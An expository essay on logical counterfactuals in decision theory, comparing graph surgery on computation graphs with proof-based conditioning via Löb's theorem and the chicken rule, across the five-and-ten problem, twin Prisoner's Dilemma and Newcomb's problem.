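# Graph surgery and proof-based conditioning as accounts of logical counterfactuals

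## The question: what if a fixed program had returned something else?

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output. Ordinary counterfactuals concern events that might have gone differently, such as a wet match that might have lit if it had been dry. A deterministic program always returns the same output from the same starting point, so "if this program had returned 10 instead of 5" supposes something impossible, much as "if 7 had been even" does. Some authors call such claims counterpossibles or counterlogicals.

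Logical counterfactuals matter in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good, because most decision theories rank actions by what would happen if the agent took them. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to define a procedure that takes a description of any decision problem and identifies the best available action. They found the difficulty easiest to see when both the procedure and the world are deterministic. The procedure will select exactly one action, but to select well it has to compare that action with others it will never select.

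### A program inside a program

Let A() be the agent's program, which returns an action, and let U() be the world's program, which returns a payoff. The brackets are empty because neither program takes input, since the whole situation is already in the code. U() may run A() and use the result to compute the payoff. Each program has access to the other's source code and its own through quining, a technique that lets a program reproduce its own text.

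*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the standard small example, the five-and-ten problem. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money counts. U() returns 5 if A() returns 5, and 10 if A() returns 10.

The agent should obviously take the $10, but it is much harder to state the comparison that makes this the right choice. Suppose A() returns 10. The case against taking the $5 then rests on a claim about what U() would have returned if A() had returned 5, but A() never returns 5 in any run of these two programs. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out, rewinding the world does not help, because a deterministic world would play out the same way again. An agent whose decision function f gives f(x) = b still has to ask what would happen if f(x) = c. One could edit A() to return 5, but the result would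 be a different program, and the question was about the original. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises a further puzzle: if a deterministic algorithm had to violate the laws of logic to return something else, which laws would it violate, and how would that affect other algorithms? The paper leaves open whether these questions are meaningful.

Conditional probability, the usual way of reasoning from a supposition, gives out at the same place. The probability of one thing given another is the probability of both divided by the probability of the second. For an agent that is certain it will take the $10, this yields

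P(U() = 5 | A() = 5) = P(U() = 5 and A() = 5) / P(A() = 5) = 0/0,

which has no value. People often reply that no real agent is quite certain of its own behaviour, if only because hardware fails. Demski and Garrabrant answer with an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and in that case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. The division now has a result, but the result describes an insane agent on the right-hand path, and if that is the agent's reason for always going left, something has gone wrong. A little uncertainty makes the conditional probability defined without making it reasonable.

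### Observing a value and setting it

Researchers who study causation use causal graphs to reason about an action without treating it as evidence. Each node in the graph is a variable, and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Woodward (2007) uses the example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes both low readings and storms, so the graph has one arrow from pressure to reading and another from pressure to storm. Someone who observes a low reading should expect a storm, unless the needle was pushed down by hand, because then the hand has replaced the air pressure as the cause of the reading. Setting a variable means overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving every other mechanism alone, so that only the variable's effects can change.

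The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a case in which the distinction changes a decision. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, with probability 0.2, and cannot tell when. The deficiency raises her probability of eating a banana from 0.1 to 0.9 and, separately, raises her probability of a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. She gains 1 unit of utility from a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. She gets a migraine on about 65% of the mornings when she eats a banana and about 12% of the others. If she treats her choice as an observation, the expected utility is about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so she should not eat the banana. If she treats it as a setting, the chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way, because bananas do not cause migraines. The expected utility is then −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so she should eat it.

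Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should evaluate its actions in the second way. It gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem as long as someone has supplied a graph with a node for the action and an arrow from that node to the payoff. Setting the node to 5 gives a payoff of 5 and setting it to 10 gives a payoff of 10, whatever A() returns, and the calculation doesn't involve dividing by zero.

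### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Causal arrows do not capture every way in which one program's output can bear on the rest of the world. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. They play once, without communicating, and each either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The payoffs are these:

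| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 2 for each | 0 for the agent, 3 for the other |
| **The agent defects** | 3 for the agent, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

Neither twin's action causes the other's, so the causal graph has no arrow between them. A twin that sets its own action therefore holds the other's fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p. Both twins reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

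The other line of reasoning starts from the fact that both agents run the same algorithm. If the algorithm returns C, both cooperate and each gets 2. If it returns D, both defect and each gets 1. The two outcomes in the table where the actions differ cannot occur. Many decision theorists still hold that defection is rational, because an agent gets more by defecting whatever the other agent does. Soares and Fallenstein favor cooperation, because the causal calculation varies one action while holding fixed another that must logically match it. They add that a similar dilemma could arise without perfect copies, for example between an artificial agent and its own programmers, if they knew its workings well enough to predict its choice with 90% accuracy.

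Classical game theory also assumes that others stay as they are while one agent deviates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for learning among several agents, drops this assumption. The modeller specifies in advance which dependencies between agents are possible, for instance because of genetic kinship or because a designer makes a program play against itself. When an agent considers an action that has zero probability under its current policy, it infers that some universe other than the actual one must hold, and it uses those dependencies to work out what would follow. This gives the 0/0 a value that comes from the modeller's specification.

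### "If … then" in classical logic

The twins are logically linked, so it is natural to look for a logical way to express what follows from an output. The simplest conditional in classical logic is the material conditional, written P → Q. It is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case, whether or not P and Q are connected.

One consequence is that a false statement implies everything, which logicians call the principle of explosion. For example, if 2 + 2 = 5, then subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n. Every number then equals zero, and so equals every other number. "If 2 + 2 = 5, then 3 = 100" is therefore a true material conditional, and so is "if 2 + 2 = 5, then 3 ≠ 100", whose second half is true anyway.

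Suppose that A() returns 5 in the five-and-ten problem. The conditional A() = 10 → U() = 10 is true, but A() = 10 → U() = 0 is also true, only because A() does not return 10. Their truth alone therefore doesn't show that the first is the sensible one. Yet people do distinguish sensible impossible suppositions from silly ones. Soares and Fallenstein mention the open question whether P = NP, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P = NP, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail, and this claim would seem just as reasonable after someone had proved that P ≠ NP.

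The material conditional can even make a program impossible to run as written. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* considers a sender that has to get one bit to a receiver. Its instruction is to skip sending if it knows that "if I skip, the bit will arrive", and otherwise to send. If the quoted sentence is a material conditional and nothing else will deliver the bit, the sender cannot follow this instruction. When it is about to send, it knows that it is not skipping, so the conditional is trivially true and it should skip. When it skips, the conditional is false, so it should send. The paper replaces the material conditional with a counterfactual, "if φ were the case, then ψ would hold". For a match that is both wet and defective, the material conditional "if the match is dry, it lights" is true because the match is wet, but the counterfactual is false because the match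 would not light even if it were dry.

### Proofs about proofs

An agent that is still computing its output cannot look up which conditionals are true, but it can search for conditionals that it can prove in a formal theory. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, PA consists of a few basic axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A machine can check whether a list of sentences is a valid proof in PA. Programs and their runs can be coded as numbers, so "A() = 5" and "U() = 10" can be written as sentences of arithmetic, and PA can prove or refute many such sentences.

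Proofs can also be coded as numbers, so PA can prove things about its own proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes two notations that are easy to confuse. PA ⊢ φ is a statement from outside the theory that φ has a proof in PA. □φ is a sentence inside the theory meaning that some number codes such a proof, and it can appear as a step in PA's proofs.

PA proves only truths about the whole numbers, so one might expect it to be able to prove □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ", for every sentence φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it cannot. Löb's theorem, in words: if PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ. In symbols:

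if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. This is Löb's theorem. PA also proves a formalized version of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes as □(□φ → φ) → □φ, where □φ means that PA proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in words, is that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is in fact consistent. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ is the sentence "PA does not prove a contradiction", and the theorem reads:

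if PA ⊬ ⊥, then PA ⊬ ¬□⊥.

This is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no proof in PA would prove that PA is consistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, an agent that reasons in PA can't prove "PA does not prove φ" for any φ.

A primer by Patrick LaVictoire, introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), explains what such theorems have to do with choice. LaVictoire says that Löb's theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. Levine's benign example is FairBot, a program that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other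 will. To see why, let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can verify this, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ φ. Both programs therefore cooperate, and φ is true because it is provable. The same mechanism can also work against an agent. In the five-and-ten problem, it can lead an agent that searches for proofs about its own output to take the $5.

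Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways of evaluating an output that a program may never return. Graph surgery represents the computation as a graph, overrides the node for the agent's output with each candidate value, and recomputes everything that depends on it. Proof-based conditioning evaluates each action a using the conditionals of the form A() = a → U() = u that are provable in the agent's formal theory.

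## Setting a node in the computation graph

Graph surgery has four steps:

1. Find the node that stands for the value in question.
2. Delete the rule that normally computes that value.
3. Write in the new value by hand.
4. Recompute every node downstream, in order, and leave all other nodes as they were.

Suppose a program has three lines: x := 3, y := x + 1 and z := 2y. Running it gives y = 4 and z = 8. To find what z would have been if y had been 10, graph surgery replaces the second line with y := 10 and runs the third, which gives z = 20. Setting a node changes only the values computed from it, so x stays at 3, even though the deleted line would give y = 10 only if x were 9.

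Surgery on A() changes only the value that A() passes on. Rewriting A() to return something else also changes its text, and with it the result of any other program that reads that text.

### Intervening on a program

*From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) defines intervention for programs in general. The programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, and the tape stores the values of numbered variables. An intervention fixes selected variables at chosen values by turning a program T into a new program I(T). I(T) first writes the chosen values on the tape. Then, before each of T's original instructions, it checks whether the machine has reached a cell that belongs to a selected variable. If it has, the machine carries out the instruction without changing that cell.

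A selected variable keeps its value throughout the run. Setting it only at the start would not be enough, because a later line could overwrite it.

Icard's example concerns Alf's neighbours, Bea and Cam. Each would help if Alf were in trouble, but not if the other was already helping. Each looks once to see whether the other is there, then gets ready and goes without looking again. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, and every variable starting at 0, the program is:

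```
if AlfInTrouble = 1 and CamGoes = 0 then BeaPlans := 1
if AlfInTrouble = 1 and BeaGoes = 0 then CamPlans := 1
BeaGoes := BeaPlans
CamGoes := CamPlans
```

Three interventions give these results:

| Values held fixed | BeaPlans | CamPlans | BeaGoes | CamGoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfInTrouble = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AlfInTrouble = 1, BeaGoes = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AlfInTrouble = 1, BeaGoes = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

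If Alf were in trouble, both neighbours would go. If Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would stay at home, because BeaGoes would already be 1 when the second line runs. Both judgments seem right, although the standard logic of causal models does not allow both. The last row, which is not one of Icard's cases, shows that after the deletion Bea plans to go but does not, because the third line no longer has any effect.

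We can also use interventions to test for arrows. By Icard's definition, X is a direct cause of Y if two interventions that fix every variable except Y, and differ only in the value of X, lead to different values of Y. Suppose Alf is in trouble and every variable except CamPlans is fixed. CamPlans becomes 1 if BeaGoes is set to 0 and stays at 0 if BeaGoes is set to 1, so there is an arrow from BeaGoes to CamPlans. There is no arrow from AlfInTrouble to CamGoes, because once CamPlans is fixed, CamGoes takes the same value.

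The full graph contains a loop, from BeaGoes to CamPlans to CamGoes to BeaPlans and back to BeaGoes. The loop causes no problem here because the program runs each line once, in order. Here a reader can work out the arrows from the code, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether a given arrow exists.

These arrows cover more than causation in the ordinary sense. Icard treats "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" in the same way as "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken". Another program in the paper describes an exam at which every student has a pencil. One variable is the number of students, which determines which other variables exist. Raising it by five makes the program generate five more students and check whether there are pencils for them. The extra students would all have pencils if some mechanism matches pencils to students, but probably not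 if there just happened to be enough. This broad definition suits logical counterfactuals, which concern how one value in a computation depends on another, whether or not that dependence is causal in the ordinary sense.

When a program uses random numbers, a counterfactual about an observed run must also take into account what we can infer from that run about the random draws. In Icard's example, a tortoise starts at position 1 and moves one place at every step. A hare starts at 0 and at each step has a 1/4 chance of jumping between one and seven places. In the observed run, the hare jumps one place, rests, and then jumps three, which brings it level with the tortoise at position 4. To find out whether it would still have caught up by then if it had not moved on the first step, we keep the random draws from the observed run, set the hare's position after the first step to 0, and run the program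 again. The hare reaches only 3. Its chance of catching up on the next step is 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14, since it has to jump and six of the seven possible distances are enough.

Causal models can also perform computations. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (2026) constructs causal models that simulate linear bounded automata, which are Turing machines with a tape of limited length. Each model accepts exactly the strings that its automaton accepts.

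### The five-and-ten problem

In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem, A() searches for proofs about its own payoffs. Graph surgery can compare the two options without running that search. The graph has an arrow from A()'s code to A()'s output and another from the output to U(). Surgery deletes the rule that computes the output from the code, sets the output to 5 or 10, and runs U(). Because U() returns the same number, the comparison favors the $10.

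An agent can use this calculation as its own decision procedure. A() sets its own output node to each action in turn, records the payoff, and returns the action with the highest one. A() therefore contains a graph with a node for its own output, but this circularity is harmless, as *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains. The agent needs a variable that stands for its output, which quining can provide, but it does not need to know the variable's value in advance.

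Even in this small problem, the answer depends on how the graph is drawn. U() calls A() twice, first to test whether it returns 10 and then to test whether it returns 5, and the graph above gives the sensible answer only because it uses a single node for both calls. Suppose instead that each call had its own node, that A() in fact returns 10, and that someone set only the first call to 5. The first test would fail because 5 is not 10, and the second would fail because the second call still returns 10, so U() would return nothing.

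### Why no contradiction arises

Let c be A()'s code, a its output and u the payoff. Two rules, a = f(c) and u = g(a), relate them. Here f runs the code and g is the world's program. Suppose f(c) = 5. If we add a = 10 and keep both rules, we can derive 5 = 10. By the principle of explosion, every statement about the payoff then follows, including u = 0.

Surgery deletes a = f(c) before it adds a = 10, which leaves the code c, the rule u = g(a) and the value a = 10. These imply that u = 10 but not that u = 0.

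The same holds for any graph without loops. Every node starts with either a fixed value or exactly one rule that computes it from its parents. Surgery replaces one rule with one value, so this remains true afterwards. Working downstream from the nodes without parents then gives every node exactly one value. These values satisfy all the remaining rules, so the rules cannot contradict each other. A program with loops might run forever after an intervention, but it is still deterministic, so it cannot return two different answers.

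Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) gives an example of the reasoning that surgery blocks. An agent chooses among numbered actions, each worth its number. It works out that action 7 is worth 7 and then considers action 6. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it infers that if it picked action 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7, when in fact it is worth 6. The agent is inferring the actions' values from its output, although its output depends on those values. After surgery, the rule "the output is the best action" no longer governs the output node, so setting that node to 6 implies nothing about the values of the actions.

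*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a second way to draw surgery, due to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs. Pearl adds a switch to the node. On the "idle" setting the node follows its usual rule, and every other setting forces a particular value. Both drawings lead to the same predictions, but the second shows that the agent's ordinary workings still exist and that the calculation bypasses them, so the decision need not be seen as an event without a cause.

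A consistent answer can still be wrong, however. Everything upstream of the cut keeps its old value, and so does everything that depends on those upstream values only by other routes. If a second program also ran A()'s code, setting the first program's output to 10 would leave the second returning 5. The remaining rules would be consistent, but they would describe the same deterministic code producing two different outputs.

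### Which node should the agent set?

Newcomb's problem is the usual test of where to cut the graph. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with a 99% success rate has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

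Salamon, in *Decision theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, listed three nodes that an agent might set. One is its physical action. Another is what Salamon calls its innards, the circuitry between its senses and its actions. The third is the output of the abstract algorithm that the agent runs, which is a logical node with arrows to the agent's decision, to accurate predictions of that decision, and to the decisions of similar agents. The choice of node affects what the agent does:

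| Node the agent sets | Newcomb's problem, after the predictor has scanned the agent's brain | Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with the same algorithm and no brain scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Innards | Takes only the opaque box | Defects |
| Algorithm's output | Takes only the opaque box | Cooperates |

The action has no effect on a prediction made earlier, so an agent that sets its action takes the extra $1,000. The innards did affect the scan, so an agent that sets its innards expects that the right innards will have led the predictor to fill the opaque box. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent's circuitry has no physical influence on the other agent, and only the logical node has an arrow to both decisions.

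A reply below the post points out that, whichever node the agent sets, it has to treat that node as uncorrelated with everything except the node's effects. This assumption is false for the action in Newcomb's problem, where action and prediction nearly always match.

Even with a logical node, an agent cannot influence everything that correlates with its choice. One commenter imagined a predictor that looks only at a dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot marks people with a disorder that makes them answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot marks everyone else. The commenter concluded that an agent using any of the approaches Salamon describes would take both boxes, since the choice does not affect the dot.

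### Two cuts in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Soares and Fallenstein draw two graphs of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Only the causal graph favors defection. Cutting it at the agent's action leaves the opponent's probability of cooperating at p, so the expected payoff is 2p + 1 for defecting and 2p for cooperating.

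The logical graph adds a node L for the output of the shared algorithm, with an arrow to each action. Setting L changes both actions together, so the payoff is 2 if L is set to "cooperate" and 1 if it is set to "defect". An agent that sets L therefore cooperates.

To produce this result, the agent must both add L to the graph and set L instead of its own action. If it uses the second graph but still sets its own action, surgery deletes the arrow from L to that action and leaves the opponent's arrow in place. The opponent again cooperates with some fixed probability p, and defection is again better by 1.

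Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. A random variable with an arrow to the opponent's action represents the unreliability. With the payoffs above, setting L gives:

cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.

If the opponent matches the agent with probability q, cooperation has an expected payoff of 2q and defection has one of 3 − 2q, so cooperation is better when q is above 0.75. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperation is then better for any q above 0.5005.

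### From timeless to functional decision theory

One could object that a logical node just builds in the answer its supporters want. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection in his 2009 post and replies with an argument about calculators, which the 2010 paper develops.

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987. An observer has inspected both completely and trusts them to work, but has not done the multiplication. A reliable source has told the observer that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168. To the observer, each screen has a 50% chance of showing either number. The observer might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and the same for a ticket that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669,168. But the observer should not pay even 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both screens show those numbers.

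An ordinary causal graph gets this last bet wrong. The only link between the calculators is that they came from the same factory. Once the observer knows the full physical state of each calculator, their shared origin adds no information, so the graph treats the two screens as independent. It gives the double event a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, which would make the ticket worth $25. Yudkowsky corrects the graph by adding a node for the unknown product, with an arrow from it to each screen.

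Yudkowsky claims that uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, not that numbers physically act on calculator screens. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise take no position on whether abstract computations exist as objects. Some commenters on Salamon's post still disliked the idea of abstract computations, and one proposed relating the processes in two heads directly instead.

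Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory makes the agent's own decision a node of this kind. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the agent draws a graph with nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, takes into account what it knows about the starting state of its decision process, and performs surgery on the node for that process's output. In the 2010 paper's example, Andy is a mind running on a computer. The experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., run the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fill or empty the opaque box accordingly. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. A single logical node has arrows to both Andy's choice and the copy's, so setting it to "take only the opaque box" fills the box with $1,000,000.

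The calculator argument is good evidence that a reasoner that has not finished its calculations needs logical nodes in its graph, but it does not establish that an agent should set one of those nodes when making a decision. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that someone can use graphs with logical nodes to predict events without adopting timeless decision theory.

Yudkowsky's case for the cut starts with how a causal decision theorist treats other players. After watching a thousand games of Newcomb's problem, the theorist expects anyone who takes only the opaque box to find $1,000,000 in it. When choosing for itself, the theorist no longer uses this expectation. It imagines Andy's situation with two runs of the same computation giving different results, and can see that this is impossible. An agent that sets the logical node also imagines impossible worlds, since its algorithm has only one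 output, but it does not know which of them are impossible until it has finished deciding.

Yudkowsky also gives the causal decision theorist's reply. If an outside force unknown to the predictor pressed the button for the agent, the contents of the opaque box would stay the same, and pressing "both" would be worth $1,000 more. The causal decision theorist takes this to be the proper meaning of "what if I chose differently?" The two sides predict the same result for the action the agent actually takes, so observing that result cannot show which side is right.

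Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the cut at the logical node and states it in the notation of causal graphs. Let P be the agent's beliefs, G its graph, x its observations and V the value of the outcome. Pearl's operator do(...) stands for surgery, and E for the expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules as follows:

causal decision theory: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

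FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

In the second line, FDT(P, G, x) is the variable in the agent's graph that stands for the output of its decision function on those inputs. The causal agent uses the observation x to update its probabilities, while the FDT agent uses it to determine which variable to set. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that could suppose any logical statement to be true, but they did not know how to define one, so FDT takes the graph as an input.

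In Newcomb's problem, setting this variable to "one box" gives a 99% chance of $1,000,000, for an expected value of $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" gives a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000. The causal agent assigns some probability p to the box being full and finds that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

FDT and causal decision theory both recommend smoking when a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. The lesion does not compute anyone's decision, so setting the decision function leaves the risk of cancer unchanged. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defence of causal decision theory, considers a lesion that affects the decision rule. It argues that FDT should still recommend smoking, because what other people with the same decision function do is irrelevant to the agent. The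 paper disagrees with FDT on Newcomb's problem and recommends taking both boxes.

### Separating the policy from the action

A decision function responds to what the agent sees, so one might want separate nodes for the response rule and the resulting action. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides both. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's policy, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from D̃ to D and another from D̃ to the mechanism behind the prediction. A causal decision theorist sets D, which cuts the arrow from D̃. The paper's version of FDT sets D̃, which affects the payoff through both the action and the prediction.

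The separation matters most when the agent sees the prediction's result before it acts. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The prediction now influences the action, because the agent sees whether the $1,000,000 is there. If the prediction also depended on the action, the graph would have a loop, and an agent could make the prediction false by taking one box exactly when the $1,000,000 was missing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the policy. The predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent whose policy is to take only that box when it is full, and to take the $1,000 when it is empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both boxes can expect about $11,000.

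To get the larger amount, an agent has to evaluate its policy without first updating on the full box in front of it. MacDermott and colleagues call such theories updateless and the others updateful. They combine this distinction with three ways of evaluating a choice. Evidential theories treat the choice as an observation, causal theories set it in a physical graph, and functional theories set it in a graph with logical arrows. The results are:

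| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

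Updateless causal decision theory sets the policy and still defects against its twin. Both twins compile their policies from the same source code, so setting the policy node D̃ can mean either changing the result of compilation in one machine, which leaves the other twin unaffected, or changing how that source code compiles everywhere, which changes both twins. D̃ is a logical node only in the second sense, so intervening on the policy instead of the action does not by itself produce cooperation.

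The table also casts doubt on the need for logical nodes, since updateless evidential decision theory matches FDT in all three problems using only correlations. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

Later papers examine interventions on policies more closely. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) deals with games between several agents and distinguishes changes made before they select their policies from changes made afterwards. It also allows surgery on the rule by which an agent selects its policy. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, compares decision theories by imagining an intervention further upstream, such as an education programme, that makes a whole population follow one of them.

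*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) replaces the logical node with a function. Copies and predictors are "dependants", and each dependant's policy is a given function of the agent's policy. For an exact copy, the function returns the agent's policy unchanged. This covers policies that involve chance, where two copies can share a policy and still act differently. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that the agent cooperates with probability c and that its copy does the same, with an independent random draw. The agent's expected payoff is

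2c² + 3c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + c,

so the best policy is to cooperate with certainty.

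## Choosing by what can be proved about one's own output

Proof-based conditioning requires only the source code of A() and U() and a formal theory such as PA, whereas graph surgery requires a finished graph. The agent searches for provable conditionals of the form A() = a → U() = u and takes the action with the highest u.

### From a placeholder to a proof search

The method grew out of Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the LessWrong post that proposed what became UDT. Dai imagines a decision algorithm S that knows its own source code, receives an input X and has to choose an output. If S returns Y instead of Z, every program that calls S on X receives Y, and one can trace the effects through the rest of the program's run. Dai calls these effects computational consequences. The choice also has logical consequences, which affect programs that never call S. Such a program might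 call a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. Dai treats the physical world as one more program with S somewhere inside it.

For each possible output, S forms a probability distribution over how the programs it cares about might run. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. In one example, the agent has $100 and a coin is tossed. On heads, a predictor asks for the $100. On tails, the predictor pays $10,000 if it concludes that the agent would have paid on heads. With a reliable predictor, a policy of paying has an expected final balance of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and a policy of refusing leaves the agent with $100. To compare the policies this way, the agent has to work out that its output on "heads" also determines the predictor's output. Dai assigned that task to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine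 and left its workings as an open problem.

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, replaced the subroutine with a search for proofs. The agent in Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) looks for proofs of statements of the form A() = a → U() = u, up to a fixed maximum length, and returns the action with the largest u that it has found. Slepnev tried this on Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Let 1 mean taking only the opaque box and 2 mean taking both. U() calls A() once to predict the choice and again to pay out:

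```
box1 := 1000
if A() = 1 then box2 := 1000000 else box2 := 0
if A() = 1 then return box2 else return box1 + box2
```

The conditionals A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000 both have short proofs. Neither proof depends on how A() works, only on the same program returning the same value both times. The agent therefore takes only the opaque box. By acting on the first conditional, the agent makes its antecedent true, while the second conditional's antecedent is false. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes statements such as "A() = 1" as unusual because the agent usually cannot infer whether they are true but can decide whether they are.

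The length limit was a weak point. Nothing in U() determines what it should be, and an agent without one might stop at a spurious conditional before it reached the sensible one. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which developed an idea shared with Nesov, removes the limit by giving A() and U() a halting oracle. This is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. It can also settle whether a sentence φ has a proof. Take a program that checks every possible proof in turn and stops only if it finds one of φ, and ask the oracle whether that program stops. No ordinary program can answer this for every φ, since a search that has found nothing so far might still succeed later. With the oracle, A() works as follows:

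1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1, the chicken rule, keeps out spurious conditionals. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves the two sensible conditionals from the code of U() alone. Suppose it also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. Since U() cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000 in one run, PA would prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, the agent therefore finds exactly the two sensible conditionals and takes only the opaque box.

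Because it relies on an oracle, this is a definition of a good choice and not a practical program. Slepnev describes the definition as relative to the agent's formal theory, in that the agent takes an action whenever the theory proves it optimal. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) uses no oracle. Its agent searches until it has a proof for every action, and the length of the longest proof determines how far it must extend a further search.

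### How a program can refer to itself

A() has to test sentences about A(), so it needs access to its own source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that this is possible without the program's text containing a complete copy of itself. For anything a program can do with source code, some program does the same with its own source code. A programmer can therefore write as if every language had an instruction "let s be the text of this program".

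A program can construct its own source code by quining. It consists of a template with a blank, plus a quotation of that template. When the program runs, it inserts the quotation into the blank, and the result is the program's full text. The quotation covers only the template, so the program doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein use Kleene's theorem to obtain an agent A() that applies their decision procedure to descriptions of U() and of A() itself.

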